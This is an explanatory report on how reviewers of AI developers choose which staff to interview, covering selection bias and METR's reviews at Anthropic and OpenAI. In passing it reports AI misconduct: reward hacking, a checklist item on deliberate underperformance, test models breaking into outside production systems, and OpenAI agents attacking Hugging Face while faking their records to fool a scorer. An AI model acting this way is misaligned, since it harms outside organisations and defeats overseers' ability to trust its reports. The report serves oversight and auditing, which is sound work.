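# Choosing which AI developer employees a safety reviewer interviews

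## Staff interviews in AI safety reviews and who chooses the people

Interviewing staff is one way for outside reviewers to check the safety claims of AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train and run the most capable AI models. Reviewers also read internal documents and test models. A reviewer may be a non-profit research group, an accounting firm, a law firm or a government body. A developer employs far more people than a reviewer can meet, so someone has to choose whom the reviewer interviews.

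Most outside reviews so far have consisted of tests on a model, which a reviewer can run remotely, but that is changing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe pledges by the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI to host reviewers with access like an employee's. They also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Reviewers who work inside a company can interview its staff as well as test its models.

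A review often starts from a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about their own company's models, concluding that those deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the argument. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied three kinds of unpublished evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and spoken answers in interviews with key employees.

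The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several developers, separates assessments that confirm a developer's own work from assessments that test its claims by other methods. Interviews are mostly used for confirmation, because a reviewer who wants to know how the developer measured a model's capabilities needs to talk to the people who measured them. A reviewer who wants to measure those capabilities will learn more by testing the model.

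### What an interview can add

Much of a developer's working practice is never written down. Charnock and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee interviewed for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The employee said the company had defended against reward hacks mainly by strengthening its training environments. In a reward hack, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A written list of safeguards could include stronger training environments without showing that the company relied on them most.

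Employees also have doubts they have not put in writing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that staff may tell a reviewer about lapses they have not shared with upper management. Skipped work is even harder to find in documents, because a test report lists only the tests that somebody ran.

A developer's first answer can also be unintentionally wrong. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Reviewers can easily ask this kind of follow-up question in an interview.

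Employees are still imperfect witnesses. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why they hold back: they fear retaliation from colleagues or managers, believe that speaking up will change nothing, want to keep a well-paid job, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement.

### Three employees on one claim

Suppose a developer releases a model and says it tested the model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A test of what a model can do or tends to do is called an evaluation. Outsiders can seldom judge the developer's claim from published material. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, and that their publications usually omitted the reasoning that should link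 each test to a risk.

The reviewer in the example has the test report and the scores, and can perhaps rerun some of the tests. "Thoroughly" is harder to check because it is a claim about effort. Three employees could each describe a different part of that effort.

The head of safety can tell a reviewer which capabilities the company's safety framework (its policy for managing catastrophic risks) required it to test, what result would have held up the release, who approved the release, and whether anyone asked for a delay. She probably knows the tests themselves only from a summary.

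The engineer who ran the tests knows how many days the team had, which tests crashed, which ones the team dropped, and how hard anyone tried to draw out abilities the model did not show at first. The engineer also knows which version of the model was tested, which matters because the released model may differ from the one in the report if the company continued post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves). An audit result can also stop holding when someone changes the filters, tools or instructions around the model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "configuration drift".

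A security analyst who has never seen a test score can still say whether the test machines were properly sealed off and whether other versions of the model were running untested inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recount Anthropic's disclosure that machines in its cybersecurity tests had live internet access by mistake, and that models on them broke into the production systems of three organisations. Nobody detected the incidents at first, and an engineer who looked only at the test results could honestly have called the test a success.

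The head of safety might say that the company tested for everything its framework required. The engineer might say that he had four days and left out the two slowest tests, and the analyst might say that the test machines could reach the internet. All three can be telling the truth, so if a reviewer interviews only one of them, the report will depend on which one.

Sometimes a safety claim rests directly on staff opinion. Anthropic's models began scoring so high on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer determine how capable the models were. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company then based its judgement of its model's capabilities primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The choice of respondents matters a good deal in a group that small.

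### Six ways to choose an interviewee

Choosing interviewees involves supplying the sampling frame (the full list of people who could be chosen), picking names from it (the draw), and sending the invitations. Different parties can control these steps. The table shows who usually controls each step under six ways of choosing, though a contract between the developer and reviewer can change any of this.

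| Way of choosing | Who controls the frame | Who controls the draw | Who controls the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer names the person | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| The reviewer picks from a developer's shortlist | Developer | Reviewer | Usually the developer |
| Volunteer call | Developer, which decides which teams and channels get the call | Employees, who put themselves forward | Developer posts the call; the reviewer may arrange the interviews |
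| Random selection | Developer supplies the staff list; the reviewer may check it for gaps | Chance, under a procedure that the reviewer runs | Either |
| Targeted selection | Reviewer, who builds it from documents that the developer hands over | Reviewer | Either |
| Referral by another interviewee | The interviewee, whose acquaintances make up the frame | The interviewee suggests; the reviewer decides | Usually the reviewer |

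How employees are invited to interviews determines whether the developer knows who is talking to the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews with credible anonymity, but they also recommend that the developer appoint a liaison to coordinate the review. If the liaison books every meeting, the interviews are not anonymous to the developer.

When the developer names the person, the reviewer in the example most likely meets the head of safety, or an engineer who presents well. A shortlist lets the reviewer choose, but only among people the developer has already accepted. It might include five engineers from the biology tests and nobody from the team whose cyber tests ran late. Both are forms of a developer-chosen list, which the developer draws up or narrows before the reviewer sees it.

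A volunteer call is an open invitation to staff to come forward. During the 2025 review, Anthropic posted one on its internal Slack asking for people with relevant knowledge. METR could then contact the volunteers and other employees privately. Such calls tend to attract people who have something to say and enough time to talk.

Random selection gives each person on the list a known probability of being chosen. If 40 people worked on the tests and the reviewer draws five at random, each has a one in eight chance of an interview. Nobody at the company can influence the draw. But if only one engineer knows about the dropped tests, the reviewer has a seven in eight chance of missing him, and if the list covers only the evaluation team, the security analyst cannot be chosen.

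In targeted selection, the reviewer asks to interview a specific person because of what that person did or is likely to know. For example, a reviewer might find an engineer's name in the test logs and ask to interview him. Charnock and colleagues suggest something close to this, writing that agent logs and incident reports can help reviewers decide which staff to interview. The method works only to the extent that the documents include names, and the developer decides which documents to hand over.

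Referrals from interviewees can lead a reviewer to people whom no document mentions. For example, an engineer describing the test machines might suggest talking to the analyst who looked after them. But interviewees refer reviewers to people they know, who may see things the same way.

A reviewer can combine these methods. In the example, the reviewer could target the engineer, follow his referral to the analyst, and then interview a few randomly chosen colleagues to check whether his account is typical.

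### What published proposals say about interviews

In a third-party compliance review, an independent outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues sort the reviewer's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, which include interviews with senior executives, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, which include interviews with the leaders of particular processes, show how it puts that intention into policies and processes. Operational sources, which include interviews and casual conversations with other staff, show how the work goes day to day. Technical sources, the only tier without interviews, show the models and infrastructure. Homewood and colleagues value operational sources for revealing tacit, undocumented information.

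This sorting affects which people a reviewer hears from. The paper's "minimalist" review uses only structural sources, and the authors see it as a benefit that senior staff can handle the requests. A reviewer checking the example claim this way could talk at length with the head of safety and never talk to the engineer. The "more ambitious" option adds staff interviews, and the authors think leading developers could already manage it in their first review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses the same four tiers for a company's own auditors and also classes staff interviews as operational sources. According to that second paper, auditors without interviews and walkthroughs can see what a company intends but cannot test whether its controls work in practice.

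Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that covers a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, with deep access to unpublished information. Auditors would use interviews to verify information and to explore topics that the documents cover poorly. The scope of the interviews depends on the audit's AI Assurance Level, which rates, on a four-step scale, how much confidence the result deserves.

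A first-level audit takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors receive an organisation chart and a list of key staff, and interview key staff about governance and reporting lines. At the second level, which takes months, they interview people across safety, security, policy and product to compare how the company makes decisions in practice with what its policies require. At the third level, auditors can interview all relevant personnel, and at the fourth they can do so at short notice.

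Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two not yet feasible, largely because the technical checks at those levels do not yet exist. But interviewing any relevant employee needs no new technology, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for it sooner. A good reason to ask is that second-level auditors, according to Brundage and colleagues, assume the areas they sample are representative. They have little basis for that assumption if the developer picked the interviewees.

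The proposals barely address who should choose the interviewees. Charnock and colleagues list interviews with "key members of staff" among a reviewer's sources, and the first-level audit starts from a list of key staff, but neither paper explains who decides which people are key. Homewood and colleagues distinguish the types of interview but give no rule for choosing whom to interview in each. The omission is odd because all three papers use random sampling elsewhere, yet none suggests using it to select employees for interviews. Homewood and colleagues have the reviewer test a random set of controls, Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs, and Charnock and colleagues suggest random samples of training environments.

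## How a list drawn up by the developer can mislead

A reviewer who asks to meet the people behind a safety claim often gets a list of names. Managers at the developer have already decided which teams to include, who has time, who may discuss confidential work and who would explain the work well. Each decision removes people, often for a sensible reason, and the reviewer sees only those who remain.

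### Where people drop off the list

Whoever draws up the list has to decide which teams are relevant. For the claim about thorough testing, the evaluation team is the obvious choice, but listing only that team leaves out the security analyst and the post-training staff. A list of current employees also leaves out anyone who has resigned over a concern. Fortune (2026) reported one such resignation from Anthropic.

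Managers say who is available, which can keep the busiest people off the list. These people are often working towards a release, and they know best what a team skips when time runs short. An engineer who had only four days to test one model may be rushing through the next model's tests when the reviewer arrives. His manager can truthfully say he is unavailable, and the reviewer then doesn't interview the person who could best describe the time pressure.

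Confidentiality rules can shorten the list further, because a developer may let only certain employees discuss unreleased models or security with outsiders. If it clears mostly senior staff, the reviewer will hear about the most sensitive work from people who do not do it themselves.

Companies also prefer to send people who speak well. Managers get more practice than engineers at explaining a safety programme to outsiders. A reviewer can learn a lot from someone who answers every question with exceptions and half-remembered failures, but the company is unlikely to pick that person to speak for it.

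The developer can then brief the people it has chosen. A briefing may cover only the purpose of the review and which subjects are confidential, or it may also give the company's view of disputed points, or even coach employees as some factory managers coach workers before an audit. The wording of a question can also influence the answers. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff asked whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

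A developer can also be selective after people have answered. Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify. Four then put the chance below 50%, like everyone else, and one never answered the question directly. According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or took a more pessimistic view of the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, and it rated the follow-up a minor issue. But some of the other 11 might have misread the question too. Because Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, any corrections were likely to make the result more reassuring.

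Even when the interviewees are volunteers, who comes forward depends on how the developer words the call. Employees who see it also need some belief that the review matters and enough confidence to respond.

### Concealment and honest selection

A company can use any of these steps to hide something. If it knows about the dropped tests, it could say the engineer is busy or refuse to clear him. The reviewer could not detect this from the list, because every step also has an innocent use.

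A manager acting in good faith can produce the same list. If she considers who could best explain the tests, she will think of the head of safety and an engineer who presents well. She may leave out the engineer who had four days because he is new or gets lost in detail. The reviewer then won't hear about the dropped tests, even though the manager didn't mean to hide anything.

The manager's reason for leaving people off the list matters when the reviewer asks to interview someone else. An honest manager will usually agree, but one with something to hide will look for another way to prevent or control the interview. The reason matters much less for the accuracy of the findings, since the same people are missing either way.

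Slight preferences at each step of drawing up a list can add up without anyone noticing a pattern. Suppose 100 people worked on a model's safety tests and 20 of them hold a concern. The developer narrows the list in four steps, selecting for relevance, availability, clearance and speaking ability. If each step keeps 80% of the people without a concern and 70% of those with one, about 33 of the first group and five of the second remain. The share with a concern falls from 20% to 13%.

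Rank can make a far larger difference. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. An investigator who spoke only to managers could have got an estimate a thousand times lower than the engineers', even if every manager sincerely believed it.

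Confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and because of that experience it doubts that staff can judge such effects well in a survey. It is especially sceptical of people's estimates of the upper limits of a model they have spent little time using. A senior employee may know the company's safety framework thoroughly and speak about it confidently, yet have hardly used the model.

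### Bad news that does not reach managers

A manager can nominate someone for their concerns only if she knows about them. Research on other workplaces suggests that she often won't.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The most common unspoken issues were the performance of a colleague or boss (mentioned by 37.5%) and problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35%). A fifth mentioned ethics or fairness.

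Interviewees gave several reasons for silence more often than fear of retaliation, which 22.5% mentioned. About a third cited their own inexperience or low rank, 30% a fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, 27.5% a fear of damaging relationships, and 25% a belief that speaking up would change nothing. Among the 34 who had kept quiet, about three quarters said that colleagues knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it, so a whole team can know about a problem that its managers have never heard of.

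The 85% is not a reliable estimate for workers in general. Milliken and colleagues recruited part-time business students, told them what the study was about and offered a raffle for a restaurant voucher. Students with a story to tell may have been more likely to sign up, and a reviewer who calls for volunteers has the same problem. The study does show that people will tell things they have kept from their bosses to a stranger who promises confidentiality.

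NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, from which the researchers concluded that people often stay silent because they feel powerless. If so, junior staff are likely to have more unspoken concerns than the senior staff companies tend to nominate.

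When employees do report upwards, they often soften the news. Milliken and colleagues review several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information to their superiors. People seemed most likely to do this if they wanted promotion or did not trust their supervisor, though the evidence was inconsistent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes the same habit in companies, and adds that senior executives often ignore bad news when they get it. The article's text, which Shyam (2014) reposted on a blog, cites a study of the records of 56 experienced software project managers. They wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40% of the reports made projects look better than they were. An executive who draws up an interview list from such reports may sincerely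 believe that a troubled project went well, and see no reason to include the people who worked on it.

There is much less direct evidence about AI developers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* gives reasons to expect OpenAI staff to stay silent: the company can dismiss most of them at will, they could lose large future payouts, and its whistleblowing channels run through the legal team that would also defend the company. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. A marketing agency ran that survey, so it is weak evidence about the staff of a few leading developers. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has opened an anonymous survey asking staff at six developers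 what stops them from speaking up. Its results could show whether the findings from other industries apply to AI developers.

### How large the bias can be

Survey statisticians have a formula for the error that arises when some people are more likely than others to take part. Give each employee a probability *p* of taking part in an interview and a value *Y* for the answer, such as 1 for "I have a concern" and 0 for "I have none". The average answer among interviewees then differs from the average among all staff by approximately

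bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *Y*) / *p̄*

where *p̄* is the average probability of taking part. Cov(*p*, *Y*) is the covariance, which is positive if people with a concern are more likely to take part and negative if they are less likely. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives the formula in an equivalent form, with the covariance written as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. It holds both for random samples in which some people refuse and for surveys that people choose to join.

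Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees asks for volunteers to be interviewed, and 200 of the employees (20%) have a safety concern. The table shows two possible responses.

| | Concerned staff hold back | Concerned staff come forward |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers among the 200 with a concern | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) |
| Volunteers among the other 800 | 48 (6%) | 32 (4%) |
| All volunteers | 52 | 52 |
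| Average probability of volunteering | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Covariance | −0.0064 | +0.0096 |
| Bias | −12 percentage points | +18 percentage points |
| Share of volunteers with a concern | About 8% | About 38% |

In the first case, a reviewer would conclude that concern is rare, and in the second, that it is almost twice as common as it is. 52 people answer the call in each case, so the reviewer cannot tell from the turnout which case applies.

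Employees who volunteer to talk to a journalist are probably more worried than their colleagues. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The companies replied that they had adopted stricter safety requirements or were prepared to slow down. The sources may well be right about the risks, but we can't estimate from their number how many employees agree with them.

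The bias disappears if people's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to their answers. Interviewing more people recruited in the same way does not reduce it. Doubling both groups of volunteers in the first case would give 104 people, and 8% would still hold a concern.

Bethlehem also gives an upper limit for the bias: the standard deviation of the answers multiplied by √(1/*p̄* − 1). In the example, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the limit is 171 percentage points, which rules out nothing. If 60% of staff took part, the limit would fall to about 33 points.

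Reviewers can correct for some differences between volunteers and the rest of the staff. If few security staff volunteer, a reviewer who knows the size of each team can give that team's answers more weight. This works poorly when people's concerns affect whether they volunteer, which *Estimating response probabilities*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, calls "non-ignorable nonresponse". The reviewer still would not know whether the worried members of the security team had stayed away.

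The formula also works for a developer-chosen list, where each person's probability of selection is either one or zero. Suppose 40 people ran the tests and eight of them (20%) have a concern. The developer lists ten people, only one of whom has a concern. The average probability is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.025, so the bias is −10 percentage points. The reviewer will find a concern in 10% of interviews, half the true rate.

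### What a clean set of interviews is worth

If a reviewer interviews ten people and hears of no problems, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the interviews were to reveal a problem if there had been one.

Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the team skipped important tests. If the developer would have left anyone who knew about it off the list, the interviews will reveal no skipped tests whether or not there were any. The reviewer should still put the chance at 30%, even after 50 interviews.

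Now suppose the reviewer chose the interviewees in a way that would uncover skipped tests half the time, and that nobody would report a problem that did not exist. If no interviewee reported skipped tests, the chance that tests were skipped would fall from 30% to about 18%. If the reviewer could not tell which of these two situations applied and considered them equally likely, the chance would fall only to about 24%.

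Bad news from a developer-chosen list deserves more attention. If a nominee says that the team dropped two tests, the selection is unlikely to explain it, because a developer would tend to choose people who report fewer problems. Nominees can also provide facts that the reviewer can check elsewhere, such as which version of the model the team tested. But the reviewer cannot treat their silence about problems as evidence that there were none.

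### When the developer has good reasons to choose

Developers have reasonable arguments for nominating interviewees. A list that combines the developer's nominees with people the reviewer chooses can address most of them.

One argument for letting the developer nominate interviewees is that it knows who built a particular test or can explain why it changed, which an outsider cannot easily tell from an organisation chart. Nomination works well for questions about how a system is supposed to operate, but less well for questions about what went wrong, because managers often do not know which employees have doubts. A reviewer can ask the developer to nominate people who can explain each system, and then choose others to find out what happened in practice. This requires a source of names other than the nominees, such as the staff list or work records.

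Staff time is also scarce, especially before a release, which is a reason to hold fewer or shorter interviews. Ten 45-minute interviews take seven and a half hours of staff time whether the developer or the reviewer picks the names. Reviewers do waste more time when they choose someone who turns out to know nothing relevant, though a five-minute call beforehand can prevent most of that. The developer could limit the total hours and let the reviewer decide how to use part of them. If the engineer is busy this week, the reviewer can see him next week.

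The need to protect secrets is a stronger argument for letting the developer choose whom the reviewer interviews. Brundage and colleagues warn that deeper access could expose valuable intellectual property or assets critical to national security to leaks, theft or sabotage. They recommend secure channels and legal safeguards, which control how outsiders handle what they learn. With those in place, a developer has less need to control whom the reviewer meets. It can also allow an interview but rule out certain subjects, since an engineer can explain how many days the team had without revealing how the model works.

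A developer may keep everyone who works on some highly sensitive projects away from the reviewer. A mixed list then helps only if the safety claim does not depend on those projects. If it does, the reviewer should reach a weaker conclusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a similar rule from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, under which auditors with less than a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. Under the same standards, a company's own auditors should have unrestricted access to its personnel. Outside reviewers pose a greater risk of leaks, but they too can offer only limited assurance when they cannot meet the people who did the work.

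The strongest argument for accepting the developer's list is that cooperation is often voluntary. A reviewer who insists on a free choice may get no interviews, and approaching employees without the company's agreement can bring legal trouble. The founder of AIWI told Transformer that one AI company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over a whistleblowing policy campaign in which the group had approached the company's staff. METR acknowledged that its 2026 pilot with several developers "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Interviews with nominees are usually better than none, because the reviewer still gets facts to check. But readers may take the published review as stronger evidence than it is, so the review should state who chose the interviewees. The argument is much weaker where a law requires the audit, because the developer cannot simply refuse to take part.

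In a voluntary review, a realistic compromise is often a mixed list, where the developer might nominate six people and the reviewer choose six more. The reviewer should keep the two groups' answers separate, because a difference between them may show how much the developer's nominations skewed the answers. If three of the reviewer's choices mention skipped tests and none of the developer's nominees do, the reviewer has good reason to ask for more interviews, though with groups this small the difference could also be due to chance.

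A mixed list will not help much if the reviewer has to choose from a pool the developer has already narrowed, or if the developer briefs all 12 people on what to say. A mixed list can also put employees at risk, because if the reviewer picks only one or two of them and the report then mentions dropped tests, their managers can easily guess who talked.

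## How interviewees were chosen in reviews of AI developers, 2025 to 2026

In five cases from 2025 and 2026, a reviewer or a developer questioned staff about safety, or arranged to do so, and published at least part of the arrangements. METR was the reviewer in four cases, three at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In the fifth, Anthropic surveyed its own staff. METR gives the most detail about its 2025 review at Anthropic, although it held only one of the interviews it had hoped to hold.

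### One interview after an open call

METR officially began its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft and let the team discuss it with staff in a shared Slack channel. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked whether the company could confirm each one. One assumption was that the model had no training aimed at silently reducing a dangerous capability, and another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in training. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it wasn't withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

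After reading the company's official answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. An employee who has read an official answer may repeat it or hesitate to contradict it. The reviewer can learn more by comparing that answer with the account of someone who has not read it and can only describe what they know.

Anthropic responded with an open call on Slack. METR could also approach other employees, so the pool was wide in principle. METR does not say how it would have chosen among them or whether it had a staff list.

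METR also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available inside the company so that employees could read the answers. This is a good safeguard, because employees whom METR would never meet could spot a false answer. But it could have shrunk the pool of potential interviewees who had not seen the checklist. A reviewer who wants both safeguards could hold the interviews first and circulate the answers afterwards.

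METR had interviewed one employee by the time it published the review on 28 October, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency between the checklist and what this employee believed. METR does not say how many people volunteered, whether the interviewee was one of them, what the interviewee's job was, or why there was time for only one meeting.

A single interview is a weak check on these ten assumptions, which cover training methods, behaviour in tests, the computation a model performs between words, and the technical access that METR received. Few employees would know about all of these. Several of the assumptions are also that nobody at the company knows of a problem. A single interview could disprove such a claim if the employee knew of a problem, but would otherwise do little to confirm it.

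Suppose 20 employees know enough to discuss one of the assumptions, and four of them know something that contradicts the company's answer. A reviewer who interviews one of the 20 at random has a 20% chance of finding one of the four. The chance of finding at least one rises to 51% with three interviews and 72% with five. METR could have learned much more from a few more interviews.

Anthropic staff also answered METR's follow-up questions in calls. Those calls provided the company's evidence, while the structured interview was meant to check it. METR does not say who chose the staff on the calls. A reader who sees that the review drew on "interviews with key employees" could easily imagine more independent checking than took place. METR reports one correction to the checklist, on chain-of-thought training, which came after it asked the company for more detail and not from the interview.

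The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, and made no changes. METR understood the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions. But METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers, so outsiders cannot check the employee's account against them.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This answer covers only concerns that employees had formally reported. If Anthropic's staff resemble the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, some concerns would never have reached the people who answered METR's question, and more interviews could have picked those up.

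### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour while its own investigation was going on. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

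The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August. On the second visit, they cleared up questions about how the company had built its datasets and ran more experiments. On the third, they received a fuller set of transcripts, because METR had told OpenAI that the earlier data was incomplete.

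The natural people to interview were the OpenAI staff handling the incident. METR thanks OpenAI staff for making time to answer questions and collect data during an unusually busy period. METR does not say in its introduction how many people it spoke to, or whether it or OpenAI chose them.

METR relied mainly on records. It had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. From these it worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The choice of interviewees could hardly have changed those counts, but they could have been different if OpenAI had supplied different records.

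Some questions still needed an answer from inside the company, because the agents' transcripts could show what the agents believed about the automated scorer but not how OpenAI had set it up. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, so they put great effort into faking their records. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

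The return visits also helped. METR at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a phase of a project. It learned only on the third visit that this was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had directed hundreds of others. A reviewer who gets one short visit has to choose interviewees before understanding the records. On a later visit, the reviewer knows what to ask and has a better idea of who could answer.

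OpenAI also influenced who was worth interviewing by deciding what the investigation covered, which can narrow the pool without the developer rejecting anyone. It set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process or its plans for preventing a repeat. METR therefore had little reason to interview the people who had dealt with earlier warning signs, or the managers who decided how to respond.

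A narrow scope was reasonable, since three people had six days to study a very complicated attack. But a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI should have anticipated the attack would need testimony about the months before it.

Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR had secured the right to give a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

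METR says it knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It defends this approach by arguing that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that companies need some incentive to share information voluntarily. It also stands by its substantive conclusions and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming.

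This defence is reasonable, and the two extra visits support it, but a reader cannot see which judgement calls METR made differently. The same pressure could affect interviews, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to insist on meeting an employee the company would prefer to keep out of the investigation. METR does not say that this happened at OpenAI. A reviewer could reduce the risk by securing the right to choose some interviewees before the work starts, when asking for it does not look like an accusation.

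### Permission to share confidential information

Anthropic's models broke into systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently.

Under the September 2026 agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and has access to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information with it. The two sides can agree to extend the first term of eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

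The permission to share confidential information removes one of the steps at which employees can be dropped from a developer's list of potential interviewees. A general permission would let METR directly approach the engineers who set up or monitored the tests. But in its outline of the agreement, Anthropic does not say who selects the interviewees, whether the permission covers every employee, or whether staff can talk to METR without their managers knowing.

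The outline also mentions only Anthropic's own employees. One outside partner built all four evaluations in which the incidents occurred, so some of the people who know what went wrong may work for the partner. METR would need the partner's cooperation as well as Anthropic's to interview them.

Employees who worked on Anthropic's first account of the incidents would be useful interviewees too. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures because it thought its models had believed they were attacking a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic says its wish to disclose the incidents quickly limited the first analysis. The people who did that analysis could tell METR what they had time to check and whether anyone doubted the initial conclusion.

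They could also explain a gap in the first search. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR's outside review, it discovered a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident there, before METR had published anything about it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

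METR does not appear to have published its results yet. Its list of posts, *Updates*, included nothing from this investigation as of 23 November 2026. The list also omits METR's report on the OpenAI agents, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the results are unpublished. An eight-week investigation that started in September would have ended by late November, but the two sides may have started later or extended the work.

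### About fifteen interviews in eleven weeks

METR's largest reported set of interviews at Anthropic concerned whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports roughly 15 interviewees. METR also had employee surveys and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing.

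The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly one interview for every two weeks of one person's work, so METR must have spent most of its time on other evidence.

Lorica gives the number of interviewees but not who chose them or which teams they came from. Fifteen people could describe a large part of a company's research if they were spread across training, evaluation and infrastructure rather than drawn from one enthusiastic team. Even a random draw can miss a small group. If 30 of a company's 1,000 research employees ran the largest training runs, 15 random interviews would include at least one of them only about 37% of the time.

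It is hard to guess which way a poor selection of interviewees would bias the findings. Employees who use AI heavily know most about what it can do but may overestimate how much time it saves them, while those who rarely use it may underestimate the effect. Anthropic could also benefit from either a higher or a lower estimate. Chan and Huamani report that the company was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome faster progress, but it might alarm regulators. Readers cannot correct for these possible biases without knowing how the 15 interviewees were chosen.

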